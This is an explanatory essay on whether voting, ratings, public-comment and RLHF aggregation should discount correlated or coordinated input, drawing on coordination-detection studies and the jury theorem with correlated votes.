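# Should aggregation discount correlated or coordinated input?

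## What aggregation is and what it means to discount some input

Aggregation uses a rule to combine many people's input into one result. An input can be a vote, a star rating, a written comment, a donation, or a verdict on which of two chatbot answers is better. The simplest rule counts every person's input once. Other rules discount some inputs, which means giving them less influence. People disagree in particular about rules that discount input that closely resembles other people's, or that people sent because an organisation asked them to.

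### Three familiar cases and a newer one

Elections apply equal counting most strictly. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), a dispute over the seats in Alabama's legislature, the U.S. Supreme Court imagined a state that gave votes in one area "two times, or five times, or ten times the weight" of votes elsewhere. The Court held that diluting a citizen's vote denies the right of suffrage. Election officials also don't ask why a voter chose as she did, so if a thousand members of one church vote the same way on their minister's advice, the count rises by a thousand.

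Shopping and film sites adjust their averages more freely. Amazon once showed a plain average of customers' star ratings. In 2015 it switched to a machine-learning model that gives more weight to newer, more helpful and verified reviews, as GeekWire reported in *Amazon changes its influential formula for calculating product ratings*. Amazon still says that recent reviews and reviews from confirmed buyers count for more. IMDb also publishes a weighted average, and it may change the weighting when it detects unusual voting activity, according to its ratings FAQ as quoted on the site's forum.

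The third case is the public consultation. Before a US federal agency adopts a regulation, it generally has to publish a draft and invite comments from anyone, usually for 30 to 60 days. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), the agency must reason from the whole record, which includes the comments along with scientific data, expert opinions and other facts, and may not decide by comparing the number of comments for and against. A comment therefore matters for its content, and a second copy adds nothing new. Agencies still count the comments, however. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, suggested in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) that an agency might post one representative example of identical comments online, as long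 as any total it reports includes all the copies. ACUS took no position on what, if anything, an agency should make of that total.

Developers of AI models aggregate people's input too, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people, usually hired annotators, two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. From many such comparisons they train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then they adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the usual formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the reward model puts the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers A at

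1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The probability is one half when A and B have equal scores, and it approaches one as A's score rises further above B's. Training fits the scores to the recorded comparisons by minimizing the sum of penalty terms, one for each comparison.

Nothing in that sum identifies who made each comparison. By default, every comparison has equal weight, so an annotator who supplies ten has ten times the weight of one who supplies a single comparison. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) describes the same default in major open-source work on RLHF, where researchers collect finely graded feedback, reduce it to "better", "worse" or sometimes "about the same", and in effect average it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes RLHF as implicit voting. Under idealised conditions, the fitted scores rank answers in the same order as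 the Borda count, an election method that scores each option by its average rank on the voters' ballots. The training procedure therefore contains a voting rule, even if the engineers think of it as estimation.

### Weight and discount

An input's weight is the number the rule multiplies it by before adding it to the others. An ordinary ballot has a weight of 1. A discount gives an input less weight than it would have if it stood alone. Amazon gives old reviews less weight, but that is not a discount in this sense, because a review would lose weight with age even if nobody else had rated the product. IMDb's response to unusual voting comes closer, since the weight of one person's vote can depend on what other voters are doing.

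Discounts of this kind fall on blocs. A bloc is a set of people whose inputs on a question are the same or nearly so. Suppose a bloc has m members. At full weight each member counts as 1 and the bloc counts as m people. At the other end each member counts as 1/m, and the whole bloc counts as one person. Everything in between is partial weight. (A weight of zero is exclusion, which is what an election office does with a forged ballot, and it calls for a different justification.)

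Discounting people is different from discounting how much they send. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) studies software that selects arguments for participants in a deliberative poll, partly from links between items that the participants themselves assert. Under a flat rule, every asserted link has the same weight, so a coordinated group can gain influence just by asserting more links. The paper's alternative ties a link's weight to the number of distinct people who asserted it, divided by the number who have voted on that side. A group's total credit then grows with its membership rather than with the number of links its members assert. Under coordinated attack, the choice between the two rules changed the paper's measure of completeness by 0.08 to 0.12, while varying two other settings without an attack made no difference distinguishable from noise. But every member still counts as a full person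 under the alternative rule, so, as the paper points out, a group can respond by having all its members assert the same links. A rule that prevented this would have to count real people for less because they agree, which is a much bigger step than ignoring someone's tenth submission.

### A worked example: the tenants' union

Suppose 1,000 users of an AI model each choose between two answers, A and B, to a question about rents. Of the 700 who belong to no relevant organisation, 300 choose A and 400 choose B. The other 300 users belong to a tenants' union, and all of them choose A.

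If everyone counts equally, A wins by 600 to 400. If the union counts as one person, B wins by 400 to 301. If each union member has weight w, A's total is 300 + 300w against 400 for B, so they tie when w is one third.

| Weight of each union member | The union counts as | Total for A | Total for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 people | 600 | 400 | A wins |
| 1/2 | 150 people | 450 | 400 | A wins |
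| 1/3 | 100 people | 400 | 400 | Tie |
| 1/4 | 75 people | 375 | 400 | B wins |
| 1/300 | 1 person | 301 | 400 | B wins |

B leads by 100 among the unaffiliated users, so A wins only if the union counts as more than 100 people. Halving the members' weight shrinks A's margin without changing the winner, but cutting it to a quarter makes B win.

In RLHF, a change in the margin can matter too. With only these two answers to score, the best-fitting gap between r(A) and r(B) is the natural logarithm of A's weighted total divided by B's, which is about +0.41 at full weight and about −0.28 if the union counts once. Halpern and colleagues give the idealised formula for the training that follows, in which developers choose how strongly to push the model toward high-scoring answers. If a model starts out giving A and B equally often, a push of strength 1 makes it give A 60 per cent of the time at full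 weight and 43 per cent if the union counts once. With a push of strength 5, the figures are 88 and 19 per cent. Halpern and colleagues also note that many developers reduce the comparisons to a majority verdict before training. The reward model is then trained only on "A is better" or "B is better", and the result depends on whether the weight on the union's comparisons is above or below one third.

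In the example, the 400 users who chose B agree with one another on this question exactly as much as the 300 union members do. A rule that merged all identical answers would therefore leave a useless tie, with one vote for A and one for B. To discount only the union, the aggregator needs information beyond the answers, such as a membership list, a record of how often the same people agreed before, or a sign that they all arrived through the same link. Even then, no one can tell from the totals why the members agree. They may have followed their committee's recommendation or read the same leaflet, or they may agree because they all pay rent.

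### Two opposed views

The case for discounting correlated input starts with the fact that it carries less information than the same number of independent judgments. If a union official studied the question and 300 members took her word for it, the aggregator has received one person's conclusion 300 times. If she made a mistake, equal weighting counts it 300 times, while the conclusion of someone who studied the question independently counts once. A large group's majority is a good guide only to the extent that its members' errors are at least partly independent. The jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, makes this condition precise. The *Commenter's Checklist* on Regulations.gov, the US federal website for comments on draft rules, similarly tells readers that the process is "not a vote" and that a single well-supported comment may carry more weight than a thousand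 form letters. It lists labour unions, industry associations and conservation groups among the organisations that send such letters.

The opposing view starts from people's standing. Three hundred tenants who had never met and who each chose A would have counted as 300. The same tenants, holding the same opinion, count for less because they joined a union, so the rule has put a price on joining. The U.S. Supreme Court gave this thought a forceful statement in *Citizens Against Rent Control v. Berkeley* (1981). The city of Berkeley had capped at $250 what anyone could give to a committee formed to support or oppose a ballot measure, while a rich person acting alone could spend without limit. The Court struck the cap down. It objected to a limit on people who band together when the city was "placing none on individuals acting alone", and it observed that people join forces precisely because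 their separate voices "would be faint or lost". (The group in that case was fighting rent control, so the principle is hardly the private property of tenants.)

Neither source settles the example. The checklist explains how agencies read comments under a law that requires them to give reasons, and a company with 1,000 ratings is under no such law. The Berkeley case concerned a government's limit on money for political speech, and the Court did not say that everyone who counts opinions has to count them equally. The two views also conflict less directly than they seem to. The union's 300 inputs could well contain little more information than one input, even if its 300 members are owed the same say as anybody else. How much weight their inputs should get depends on what the count is for.

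### What the aggregator is trying to do

One aim of aggregation is to find the truth. Suppose the question was whether rents in the city rose faster than wages last year. That question has a right answer, and the users' choices are evidence about it. Nobody is wronged if the aggregator gives little weight to evidence it already has, and if the members did all rely on one official, a heavy discount looks reasonable. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) defends unequal weights in this way. In Community Notes, users of X rate short notes that add context to posts. The paper proposes giving more influence to raters whose ratings track a note's quality and not just their own ideology. It addresses who decides which voices count more by arguing that the task is information aggregation, not voting, so weighting people by demonstrated accuracy is ordinary practice.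 This answer is fair as far as it goes, but it depends mostly on the decision to call the task information aggregation.

Another aim is to serve people's interests fairly. Suppose instead that members were asked whether the model should first explain how to contest a rent increase or how to budget for it when a tenant asks about one. Their choices would mostly express what they want, and agreement would no longer make any of those choices redundant, since each member has their own rent to pay. Equal weight is then the natural starting point. Standard RLHF does not separate preferences from judgments about what is true. Halpern and colleagues describe it as treating annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one common truth, even where the annotators hold different values. Public consultations collect both kinds of input. Under the law that governs them, people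 can submit "data, views, or arguments". The Center for Progressive Reform, a policy research group, argues from this wording that individuals' preferences are often relevant to an agency's decision, although it accepts that rulemaking could not be a plebiscite.

The remaining aim is a result that people accept as legitimate, including those who lose. This can require steps that don't improve accuracy. ACUS asks agencies that hide duplicate comments to remember that people want to verify that theirs arrived. Secret weighting can make people less willing to accept a result, even if it improves the numbers. VaDirector, the IMDb user, complained that the site displays the votes and the plain mean but not how it weights them, and reported having removed every rating of 8 or above without getting the average down to the published score of 4.1. This is one user's complaint and doesn't show what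 users in general think. VaDirector also said that people would stop doing what IMDb penalises if they knew what it was, but a site might understandably hesitate to tell them. The developers would face the same difficulty with the tenants' union. Announcing that members count for a quarter each would be honest, but it would also give every member a reason to hide their membership.

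## Why people's inputs resemble each other, and what the data can show

Before developers can decide how much the tenants' union should count for, they need to know why its members agree. The members could agree for at least six reasons, and whether a discount is fair depends partly on which reasons apply.

### Six causes of agreement

People's answers may match because they each saw the same truth independently. If a lift is out of order, everyone who presses the button will report it. People may also share evidence or background. If they read the same newspaper or took the same course, an error in it turns up in all of their answers. A shared interest can be enough on its own, since renters tend to favour limits on rent whether or not they have read anything on the subject. Some people defer to someone they trust, such as a doctor or a minister, and adopt that person's conclusion without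 checking it. A union or a charity may openly organise people to submit something. Or one controller, either a person or a paid team, may run fifty accounts that look like fifty people.

All six causes produce correlated input, meaning inputs that agree more often than independent ones would. Open organisation and a single controller also produce coordinated input, because somebody arranged the agreement. Input is inauthentic when it misrepresents who sent it, how many people stand behind it or whether they hold the view. Fifty accounts run by a hidden controller are therefore inauthentic, whereas a union's open appeal is not.

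Several causes can also act on the same people at once. The union's members pay rent, read the same newsletter, trust the official who wrote it and received her email asking them to choose A. People can also organise without a central leader. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 122 papers, gives the example of the small investors who coordinated on Reddit in January 2021 to drive up GameStop's share price against hedge funds that had bet on its fall. The survey counts this as decentralised organisation and distinguishes it from viral trends, in which many people imitate one another without anyone planning it.

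### Five hard cases

To tell the causes apart, it helps to ask whether the people are real, whether they hold the view they express, whether they had separate evidence for it, and whether the organiser is disclosed.

| Case | Real people? | Hold the view? | Separate evidence? | Organiser disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty nurses separately report one fault | Yes | Yes | Yes | There is none |
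| 5,000 people sign a charity's form letter | Yes | Probably, with varying conviction | Mostly no | Yes, if the letter names the charity |
| Fans follow an influencer's request | Yes | Some do | Rarely | To the fans, though perhaps not to the aggregator |
| Staff submit what their employer tells them to | Yes | Unknown | Possibly a lot | Usually not |
| One person uses fifty accounts | One is | One may | One person's at most | No |

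The nurses' reports match because the fault is real, so they have the strongest claim to full weight, but a rule that penalises agreement could easily discount them. However, if all fifty nurses used the same broken pump, their reports are excellent evidence about that pump but poor evidence about other pumps of the same model.

The charity's letter contains one analysis no matter how many people sign it, but the signatures show that 5,000 people were willing to sign a request. As with the tenants' union, how much weight the signatures deserve depends on the purpose of the count.

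Fans are harder to classify, because a request from someone they admire can lead them to submit things they don't mean. Mannocci and colleagues describe a June 2020 campaign in which teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then cancelled, which inflated the expected attendance and left rows of empty seats. The teenagers were real people who presumably did dislike the candidate, but each reservation stated an intention to attend that the sender didn't have. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against the campaign under its own rules, because the teenagers neither used fake accounts nor aimed to mislead Facebook's users.

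Identity checks work worst when an employer has told its staff what to submit. The staff are all real people with real jobs, and many of them may know the subject better than anyone else who responds. But their submissions may not include what they know. If the employer had asked them to write whatever they thought, they would have supplied some of the best evidence available.

Fifty accounts run by one person are an easy case for discounting once someone has established that there is only one person. A false name doesn't establish that. Mannocci and colleagues point to participants in the Arab Spring protests who hid their identities from government surveillance. Someone who uses one invented name for safety is still one person with one view. Fifty accounts warrant a discount because they count the same person forty-nine extra times.

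### Why one pattern fits several causes

Suppose that fifty accounts all report a fault in a particular infusion pump. If they belong to fifty honest nurses, each with a 0.99 probability of noticing the fault, the probability that all fifty report it is 0.99^50, or about 0.6. If one person runs all the accounts, the probability is close to 1. Unanimity is therefore less than twice as likely with one person as with fifty nurses, so it is only weak evidence that one person runs the accounts.

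Disagreement would be more informative if the fault were harder to spot. If each nurse had a 0.9 probability of noticing it, fifty independent nurses would all notice it only about once in 200 times. But nurses who notice nothing file no report, so a complaints system contains almost no dissent. A controller who knows that unanimity looks suspicious can also have a few accounts disagree.

Ratings give particularly little information about why people's inputs match. A star rating or a choice between A and B has very few possible values, so people with nothing in common will often give the same one. Written text and posting times give more information. Fifty nurses would probably describe the fault in different words on different days, while the charity's 5,000 signers would send the same words within a week or so of its email. These differences distinguish the nurses from the signers, but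 they don't distinguish the signers from one person with fifty accounts, who may also paste the same text many times.

Mannocci and colleagues divide coordination into actors, actions and intent. Actions are usually visible, but actors can misrepresent themselves and intent is typically unknown. Most detection methods therefore start from actions, and an analyst has to infer who is acting and why.

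### How detectors work

Researchers who study social media have done most of the work on detecting coordination. In the most common approach that Mannocci and colleagues describe, an analyst first selects a set of accounts, often the most active ones. She then links any two accounts that did the same thing, such as sharing the same web address, using the same hashtag or reposting the same post, even if the account holders have never been in contact. Finally, she removes the weak links and runs an algorithm that looks for groups of accounts with many strong links to each other.

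The strength of a link can be a plain count of shared items, but many methods give rare items more weight. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, multiply the number of times an account used an item by

ln(1 + N/n),

where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, a link that ten of them shared gets a multiplier of 4.6, and one that 500 shared gets 1.1. Each account then has a list of numbers, one per item, and the similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists. It is 0 if they have no item in common and 1 if they used the same items in the same proportions.

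Many detectors also consider timing, counting a shared action only if the two accounts performed it within a set interval. The intervals in the survey run from one second to more than a week. Short intervals suit automated or tightly scheduled campaigns, and longer ones are needed to detect people who organise loosely. Other detectors look for posts whose text is identical or above a certain level of similarity. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), a case study of coordinated campaigns, identifies copied templates as among the simplest and most persistent tactics for amplifying a message, and form letters are copied templates too.

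The analyst has to decide how similar users must be to count as coordinated. Axelrod and Paolillo (2025), in *Structure and Context of Retweet Coordination in the 2022 U.S. Midterm Elections*, note that researchers in many earlier studies set a high similarity threshold and classified every user above it as coordinated. Mannocci and colleagues find that analysts typically choose such thresholds arbitrarily.

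Silva and colleagues show that a fixed similarity threshold can flag accounts whose resemblance could easily arise by chance. In data on an information operation from Cuba, they compare a quiet pair of accounts with a much busier pair. The similarity in hashtag use within each pair was about the same, at roughly 0.74. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the hashtags among accounts while holding fixed how active each account was and, on average, how popular each hashtag was. The shuffled similarity was as high as the real one in fewer than 1 per cent of shuffles for the quiet pair and more than 90 per cent for the busy pair. A threshold of 0.7 would have flagged both pairs, even though people who post a great deal about one subject end up using the same hashtags.

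### Tests against legitimate activity

A detector that flagged every account would catch all known manipulation, so detectors must also be tested on legitimate accounts. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) was an early attempt to do this. It compared ten campaigns that Twitter (now X) had published as potentially state-backed with tweets from 527 accounts of members of the US Congress, 568 of British MPs, 818 of academic and professional security researchers and 543 random users. Including politicians made the test harder and fairer than using random users alone, because politicians do coordinate.

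For each group and each day, the researchers linked accounts that retweeted one another, or that posted the same text, hashtag, mention or web address within a minute of each other. They summarised the networks with 42 measures, such as the number of linked accounts and the size of the largest connected cluster. They trained a classifier on these measures to tell a campaign's activity from a legitimate group's.

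On campaigns that had also supplied the training data, the best version had a precision of 0.985, meaning that 98.5 per cent of the activity it flagged belonged to a campaign. On unfamiliar campaigns and communities, precision fell to between 0.28 and 0.64, depending on the set-up. At the low end, about seven in ten flags were of legitimate groups. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate activity that a detector flags. It differs from precision, which depends on how many legitimate groups are in the test. Vargas and colleagues don't tabulate the false-positive rate, but their average precision and recall (the share of campaign activity caught), together with the mix of groups, imply that it is very roughly between 10 and 30 per cent.

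They also examined the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook legitimate activity for a campaign. Three had an obvious explanation. Members of Congress were responding to the 2019 State of the Union address or to the president's declaration of a national emergency that February, and British MPs were marking Remembrance Sunday. Each event gave many people with similar jobs a reason to post about the same thing at once. The other seven days had no such event and fairly little coordinated activity.

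More recent tests use better statistics but can still fail. Silva and colleagues tried eight versions of their method on nine operations, each with control accounts chosen for posting on related topics at similar dates. They scored each version by how reliably it ranked operation accounts as more suspicious than controls, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best version averaged about 0.75. It did very well on the Cuban operation and one from Venezuela, but on one of the Iranian operations six of the eight versions scored below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank the ordinary accounts as more suspicious. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for topics and communities, and that some of the overlap it finds may come from shared interests.

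Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, used 26 operations to ask what counts as a coincidence. They calculated how surprising it was that two accounts acted so close together in time, under four different assumptions about chance. The two loosest assumptions spread actions evenly over a period, so any daily rhythm looked like synchrony. A stricter one kept each account's usual hours. The strictest also allowed for a rush of reactions when a post goes viral. The researchers then predicted how often an operation should be easy to detect from one type of action, such as hashtags or reposts. Under the loosest assumption the answer was 84 per cent of the time, and under the strictest it was 36 per cent. (Part of this drop comes from the data, since many items in the sample had only two users, which left the strictest model little to work with.)

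For anyone who wants to discount blocs, the most awkward finding by Iannucci and colleagues is that their search for tightly linked accounts almost always found some, even where it failed to pick out the operation. In the 51 cases where the model based on usual hours predicted that detecting the operation would be impossible, the search still returned a group significantly denser than chance 47 times. Only 15 of those groups contained more of the operation's accounts than a random draw would plausibly have included. When the researchers pooled all seven types of action, the median share of flagged accounts that belonged to the operation was between 4 and 22 per cent, and the rest were controls. Their method recovered operations better than 20 earlier methods on the most informative types of action, although they gave it the true size of the group to look for.

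Size matters as well. Iannucci and colleagues derive the strength of signal at which a fast test starts to detect a group of k accounts among n, which for groups larger than about √(2n) is

√(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1)).

The signal is how far an average pair in the group differs from unrelated pairs, in standard deviations. Among 1,000 accounts, a bloc of 300 can be detected at a signal of 0.016, while a bloc of 50 requires 0.58, about 37 times as much. Real data don't meet all the formula's assumptions, but the tenants' union is still far easier to detect than the person with fifty accounts if the accounts in each group behave equally alike.

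Some of the apparent errors in these tests may not be errors. Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024), who assembled the data for both 2026 studies, warn in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* that the control accounts may include spammers promoting cryptocurrency. A detector that flagged those spammers would be right, but the evaluation would count it as wrong. The labels may also make detectors look better than they are, because they cover only operations that a platform had already found, and those are presumably easier to find than the ones it missed.

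A larger gap is that none of these tests used a petition, a union drive or a charity's form letter. The closest case is members of Congress. Mannocci and colleagues reviewed 122 papers and found that coordination that was authentic, spontaneous and harmless was "completely unstudied". The papers that tried to measure authenticity relied mostly on scores for how automated an account looks. Those scores can't distinguish hired trolls from enthusiastic fans, because people run both kinds of account by hand. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2022) uses these two groups as examples of harmful and harmless coordination.

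### What a flag is worth

Even a much better detector would leave a problem, because the share of its flags that are correct depends on how common single-controller clusters are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform has 1,000 tight clusters of accounts, and 20 of them (2 per cent) each have a single controller. A detector flags 90 per cent of those 20 and 5 per cent of the honest clusters.

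| | One controller | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |

Of the 67 flagged clusters, 49 (about 73 per cent) are honest. If every honest cluster were the size of the tenants' union, cutting the weight of all 67 would reduce the influence of 14,700 real people to catch 18 controllers.

A false-positive rate of 5 per cent is also more favourable than the rough figures for Vargas and colleagues' classifier on unfamiliar groups. At 20 per cent, the detector would flag 196 honest clusters, and 92 per cent of its flags would be wrong. With the original error rates, most flags would be correct if controllers ran more than about 5 per cent of clusters, but a research dataset can't show what that percentage is. In the data on an operation from the United Arab Emirates, for instance, 2,822 operation accounts and 450 control accounts passed Silva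 and colleagues' filters, but that proportion doesn't measure how common such accounts are on the platform.

A second check can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. An independent test with the same error rates would confirm about 16 of the controlled clusters among the 67 flagged, and only two or three of the honest ones. Another measure of similarity would not be independent, because politicians who post the same hashtag on Remembrance Sunday will probably post similar text as well.

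Evidence about the accounts themselves is more promising. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes 68 accounts that posted political material, 21 of which had names made up of "user" followed by 12 to 14 digits. Many of these had generic profile pictures and empty biographies, and the campaign also used synthetic voices. Tenants who share a landlord have no particular reason to share these features. An aggregator that can verify its users' identities can also check whether fifty accounts belong to fifty people. That would expose one person with fifty accounts, but it would not detect coordination among the employer's staff, because each of their accounts belongs to a different person.

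## The argument from accuracy and the jury theorem with correlated votes

An aggregator who has found a bloc still has to decide how much weight to give it. If the question has a right answer, such as whether rents in the city rose faster than wages last year, the aggregator can use probability theory to calculate that weight. The calculation starts from a result about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785.

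### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet considered a majority vote between two answers. He assumed that one answer is correct whatever the voters think, and that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing it. He also assumed that the voters are independent, so learning that one is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, a larger group (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach the right answer than a smaller one, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

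If voters judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, three voters reach the right answer by majority about 65 per cent of the time, 21 voters about 83 per cent and 101 voters about 98 per cent. As the number of voters grows, the share who are right settles near 60 per cent, so it rarely falls below half. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

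The theorem assumes that the question has a right answer, which restricts it more than it may seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of a presidential election, in which voters could be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. These are different questions with different right answers, and a ballot doesn't specify which one the voter is answering.

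### The effective number of inputs

Blocs violate the jury theorem's premise that votes are independent. Rousseau had already complained in 1762 that factions leave a state with only as many opinions as it has associations. The loss is measured by the effective number, which is the number of independent inputs that would carry as much information as a given set of correlated ones.

Suppose that n people each estimate some quantity, that each estimate has variance σ², and that every pair of estimates has the same correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error reveals nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that their errors always match. The variance of the sum of the estimates contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

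σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The mean of k independent estimates has variance σ²/k. The two are equal when

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

and this k is the effective number. For 1,000 inputs with r = 0.05, it is 19.6. Collecting more input barely helps, because k can never exceed 1/r, which is 20 here. A further million inputs would add less than half of one independent input.

A correlation of 0.05 is also easy to overlook in a single pair of voters. Two voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time will give the same answer 52 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, and 54.4 per cent of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.05.

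The formula is exact for the variance of an average, so it suits star ratings or numerical estimates. For majority votes it is only an approximation, because pairwise correlation doesn't determine how often larger groups err together. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, worked out how much this matters for three jurors who are each right 75 per cent of the time. If they are independent, their majority is right 84 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.2 between every pair, the effective number of jurors is about 2.1, but the majority's accuracy can be anything from 70 per cent, which is worse than a single juror, to 90 per cent, which is better than three independent jurors.

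In the 90 per cent case, the jurors either make at most one error or are all wrong together. The other two jurors outvote a lone error, and three errors made together produce only one wrong verdict. In the 70 per cent case, errors often come in pairs, and two errors are the fewest that can produce a wrong verdict. Kaniovski also identified a family of cases in which correlation does not change the accuracy of a simple majority, as long as the jurors are equally competent.

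The gap can be even wider in a large group. Suppose that 1,001 voters are right 60 per cent of the time on average and that their errors correlate at 0.05 because some questions are harder than others. Here are two mixes of questions that fit those figures.

| Each voter's chance of being right | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 55% on most questions (83% of them), 84% on the rest | 99.9% |
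| 68% on most questions (65% of them), 45% on the rest | 65% |

Both rows have an effective number of about 20, and that many independent voters would be right roughly 82 per cent of the time. In the upper row, voters do better than chance on every question, so a big enough majority is nearly always right. In the lower row, on more than a third of the questions, slightly over half of the voters answer wrongly, and a large group is then almost certain to be wrong. A smaller group of 101 voters facing the same mix of questions would do better, being right about 71 per cent of the time.

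### A bloc inside a larger group

When some voters copy another, the correlation is concentrated within that bloc. If 101 voters are each right with probability 0.6 and vote independently, their majority is right 98 per cent of the time. If 50 of them instead copy one other voter, those 51 form a majority, so the group is right only when that voter is, which is 60 per cent of the time.

If the aggregator counts the bloc once, 51 independent votes remain and accuracy rises to about 93 per cent. It doesn't return to 98 per cent, because discounting the copies can't recover the 50 judgements that the followers never submitted.

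A bloc can do most of this damage well before it reaches a majority:

| Voters in the bloc, out of 101 | Accuracy at full weight |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 30 | 61% |
| 51 | 60% |

Accuracy falls most steeply when the bloc reaches around 17 voters, or one sixth of the group. When the leader is wrong, the independent voters still favour the correct answer by 60 to 40, but a bloc larger than a sixth of the group usually cancels their lead.

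The same fraction appears in a model that the statistician Philip Boland published in 1989, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter, summarise. Each voter first forms an independent judgement and then, with probability f, replaces it with the judgement of an opinion leader. If the leader is wrong, a voter is right only if she didn't follow and her own judgement was correct, which has probability (1 − f)p. A very large group can overrule the leader's mistakes as long as this exceeds one half, or in other words if

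f < 1 − 1/(2p).

For p = 0.6 the limit is about 17 per cent, and for p = 0.9 it is about 44 per cent. A group of competent voters can therefore tolerate a good deal of deference. Above the limit, a very large group is right only when its leader is.

### How much weight a bloc deserves

Counting a bloc once removes the duplication, but one vote may be too little if its leader is unusually good. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, set out the best weights for independent voters of unequal competence. When both answers are equally likely beforehand, a voter who is right with probability p should have a weight proportional to

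ln(p / (1 − p)).

p/(1 − p) is the odds that the voter is right. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds on an answer by some factor, so the logarithms of these factors add up, as votes do. A voter's weight depends only on her own competence.

Shapley and Grofman give the example of five people, two of whom are right 90 per cent of the time and three 60 per cent. An equal vote among all five is right only 87.7 per cent of the time, less often than either of the best two alone. The best weights raise the group's accuracy to 92.7 per cent. Under those weights, the two strong members decide whenever they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't.

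For correlated voters, Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing the group into roughly independent blocs and giving each bloc the weight that a single voter of the same accuracy would deserve. A bloc that copies one person is as accurate as that person. If everybody else is right 60 per cent of the time, the bloc deserves one vote when she is also right 60 per cent of the time, and ln(9)/ln(1.5), or about 5.4 ordinary votes, when she is right 90 per cent of the time.

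| Weight of the 51-member bloc | Accuracy if its leader is right 60% of the time | Accuracy if its leader is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 51 votes | 60% | 90% |
| 5.4 votes | 90% | 96% |
| 1 vote | 93% | 94% |

Counting the bloc once never greatly reduces accuracy in these cases, and it is sensible if the aggregator knows nothing about the leader. But it loses two percentage points of accuracy when the leader is good.

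The best weight also depends on how the bloc reached its view. Suppose the 51 members meet, pool their independent judgements, and all submit the majority's answer. That answer is right about 93 per cent of the time, so the bloc deserves about 6.2 ordinary votes. If they had instead all copied one member who was right 60 per cent of the time, the bloc would deserve a single vote. The aggregator receives 51 identical inputs in both cases.

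It would be better still if the members submitted their judgements before the meeting. Treating a bloc as one voter works perfectly if the bloc is always unanimous, but it wastes information when members disagree. A vote of 50 to 1 inside a bloc is stronger evidence than a vote of 26 to 25, yet both are counted as the same single verdict.

Shapley and Grofman also describe a case in which unanimous agreement is a sign of error. One of three voters, unidentified, is certain to be wrong, and each of the other two is right 90 per cent of the time. A unanimous vote is therefore always wrong. Majority rule is right 81 per cent of the time, and reversing unanimous votes raises this to 82 per cent. The example depends on negatively correlated errors, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a rare possibility, and shared sources usually push errors in the same direction.

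### When large groups stay reliable

According to Kaniovski, Krishna Ladha found in 1992 that both of Condorcet's conclusions still hold if the average correlation between votes stays below a certain limit, which becomes stricter as the group grows. In 1993 Ladha studied interchangeable voters, meaning that the probability of any pattern of votes stays the same if voters swap places. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later theorem that builds on this work shows that, with one further assumption, larger groups of such voters are more reliable but never become infallible.

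*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) describes a third result, from 1995, in which Ladha modelled votes as draws from an urn of "right" and "wrong" balls. In one version, each drawn ball goes back with extra balls of the same colour, so early votes influence later ones, as they might when opinions spread from person to person. The group still does better than an individual, but it doesn't approach certainty however large it becomes. In another version, the balls don't go back, so a correct vote makes the next one slightly less likely to be correct, and the group does approach certainty.

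Pivato's own theorem covers many voting rules and questions with more than two answers. A suitable rule will almost certainly find the truth in a large enough population if the average covariance between voters (correlation before it is rescaled to run from −1 to 1) shrinks towards zero as the population grows. The average can shrink even if some pairs of voters are strongly correlated. Pivato shows that the condition can hold when people influence each other through a social network, if the network isn't too densely connected, and that it still holds after deliberation if no individual has too much influence.

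The effective number depends heavily on who is correlated with whom. If a million people each have errors that correlate at 0.5 with those of 100 friends and colleagues and at zero with everyone else's, their average carries as much information as that of about 19,600 independent people. If instead every pair correlates at only 0.05 because they all follow the same news, the effective number is 20. Strong ties within many small circles are therefore much less harmful than a weak influence on everybody, although a tight circle is easier to detect.

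### Independence given the truth and common causes

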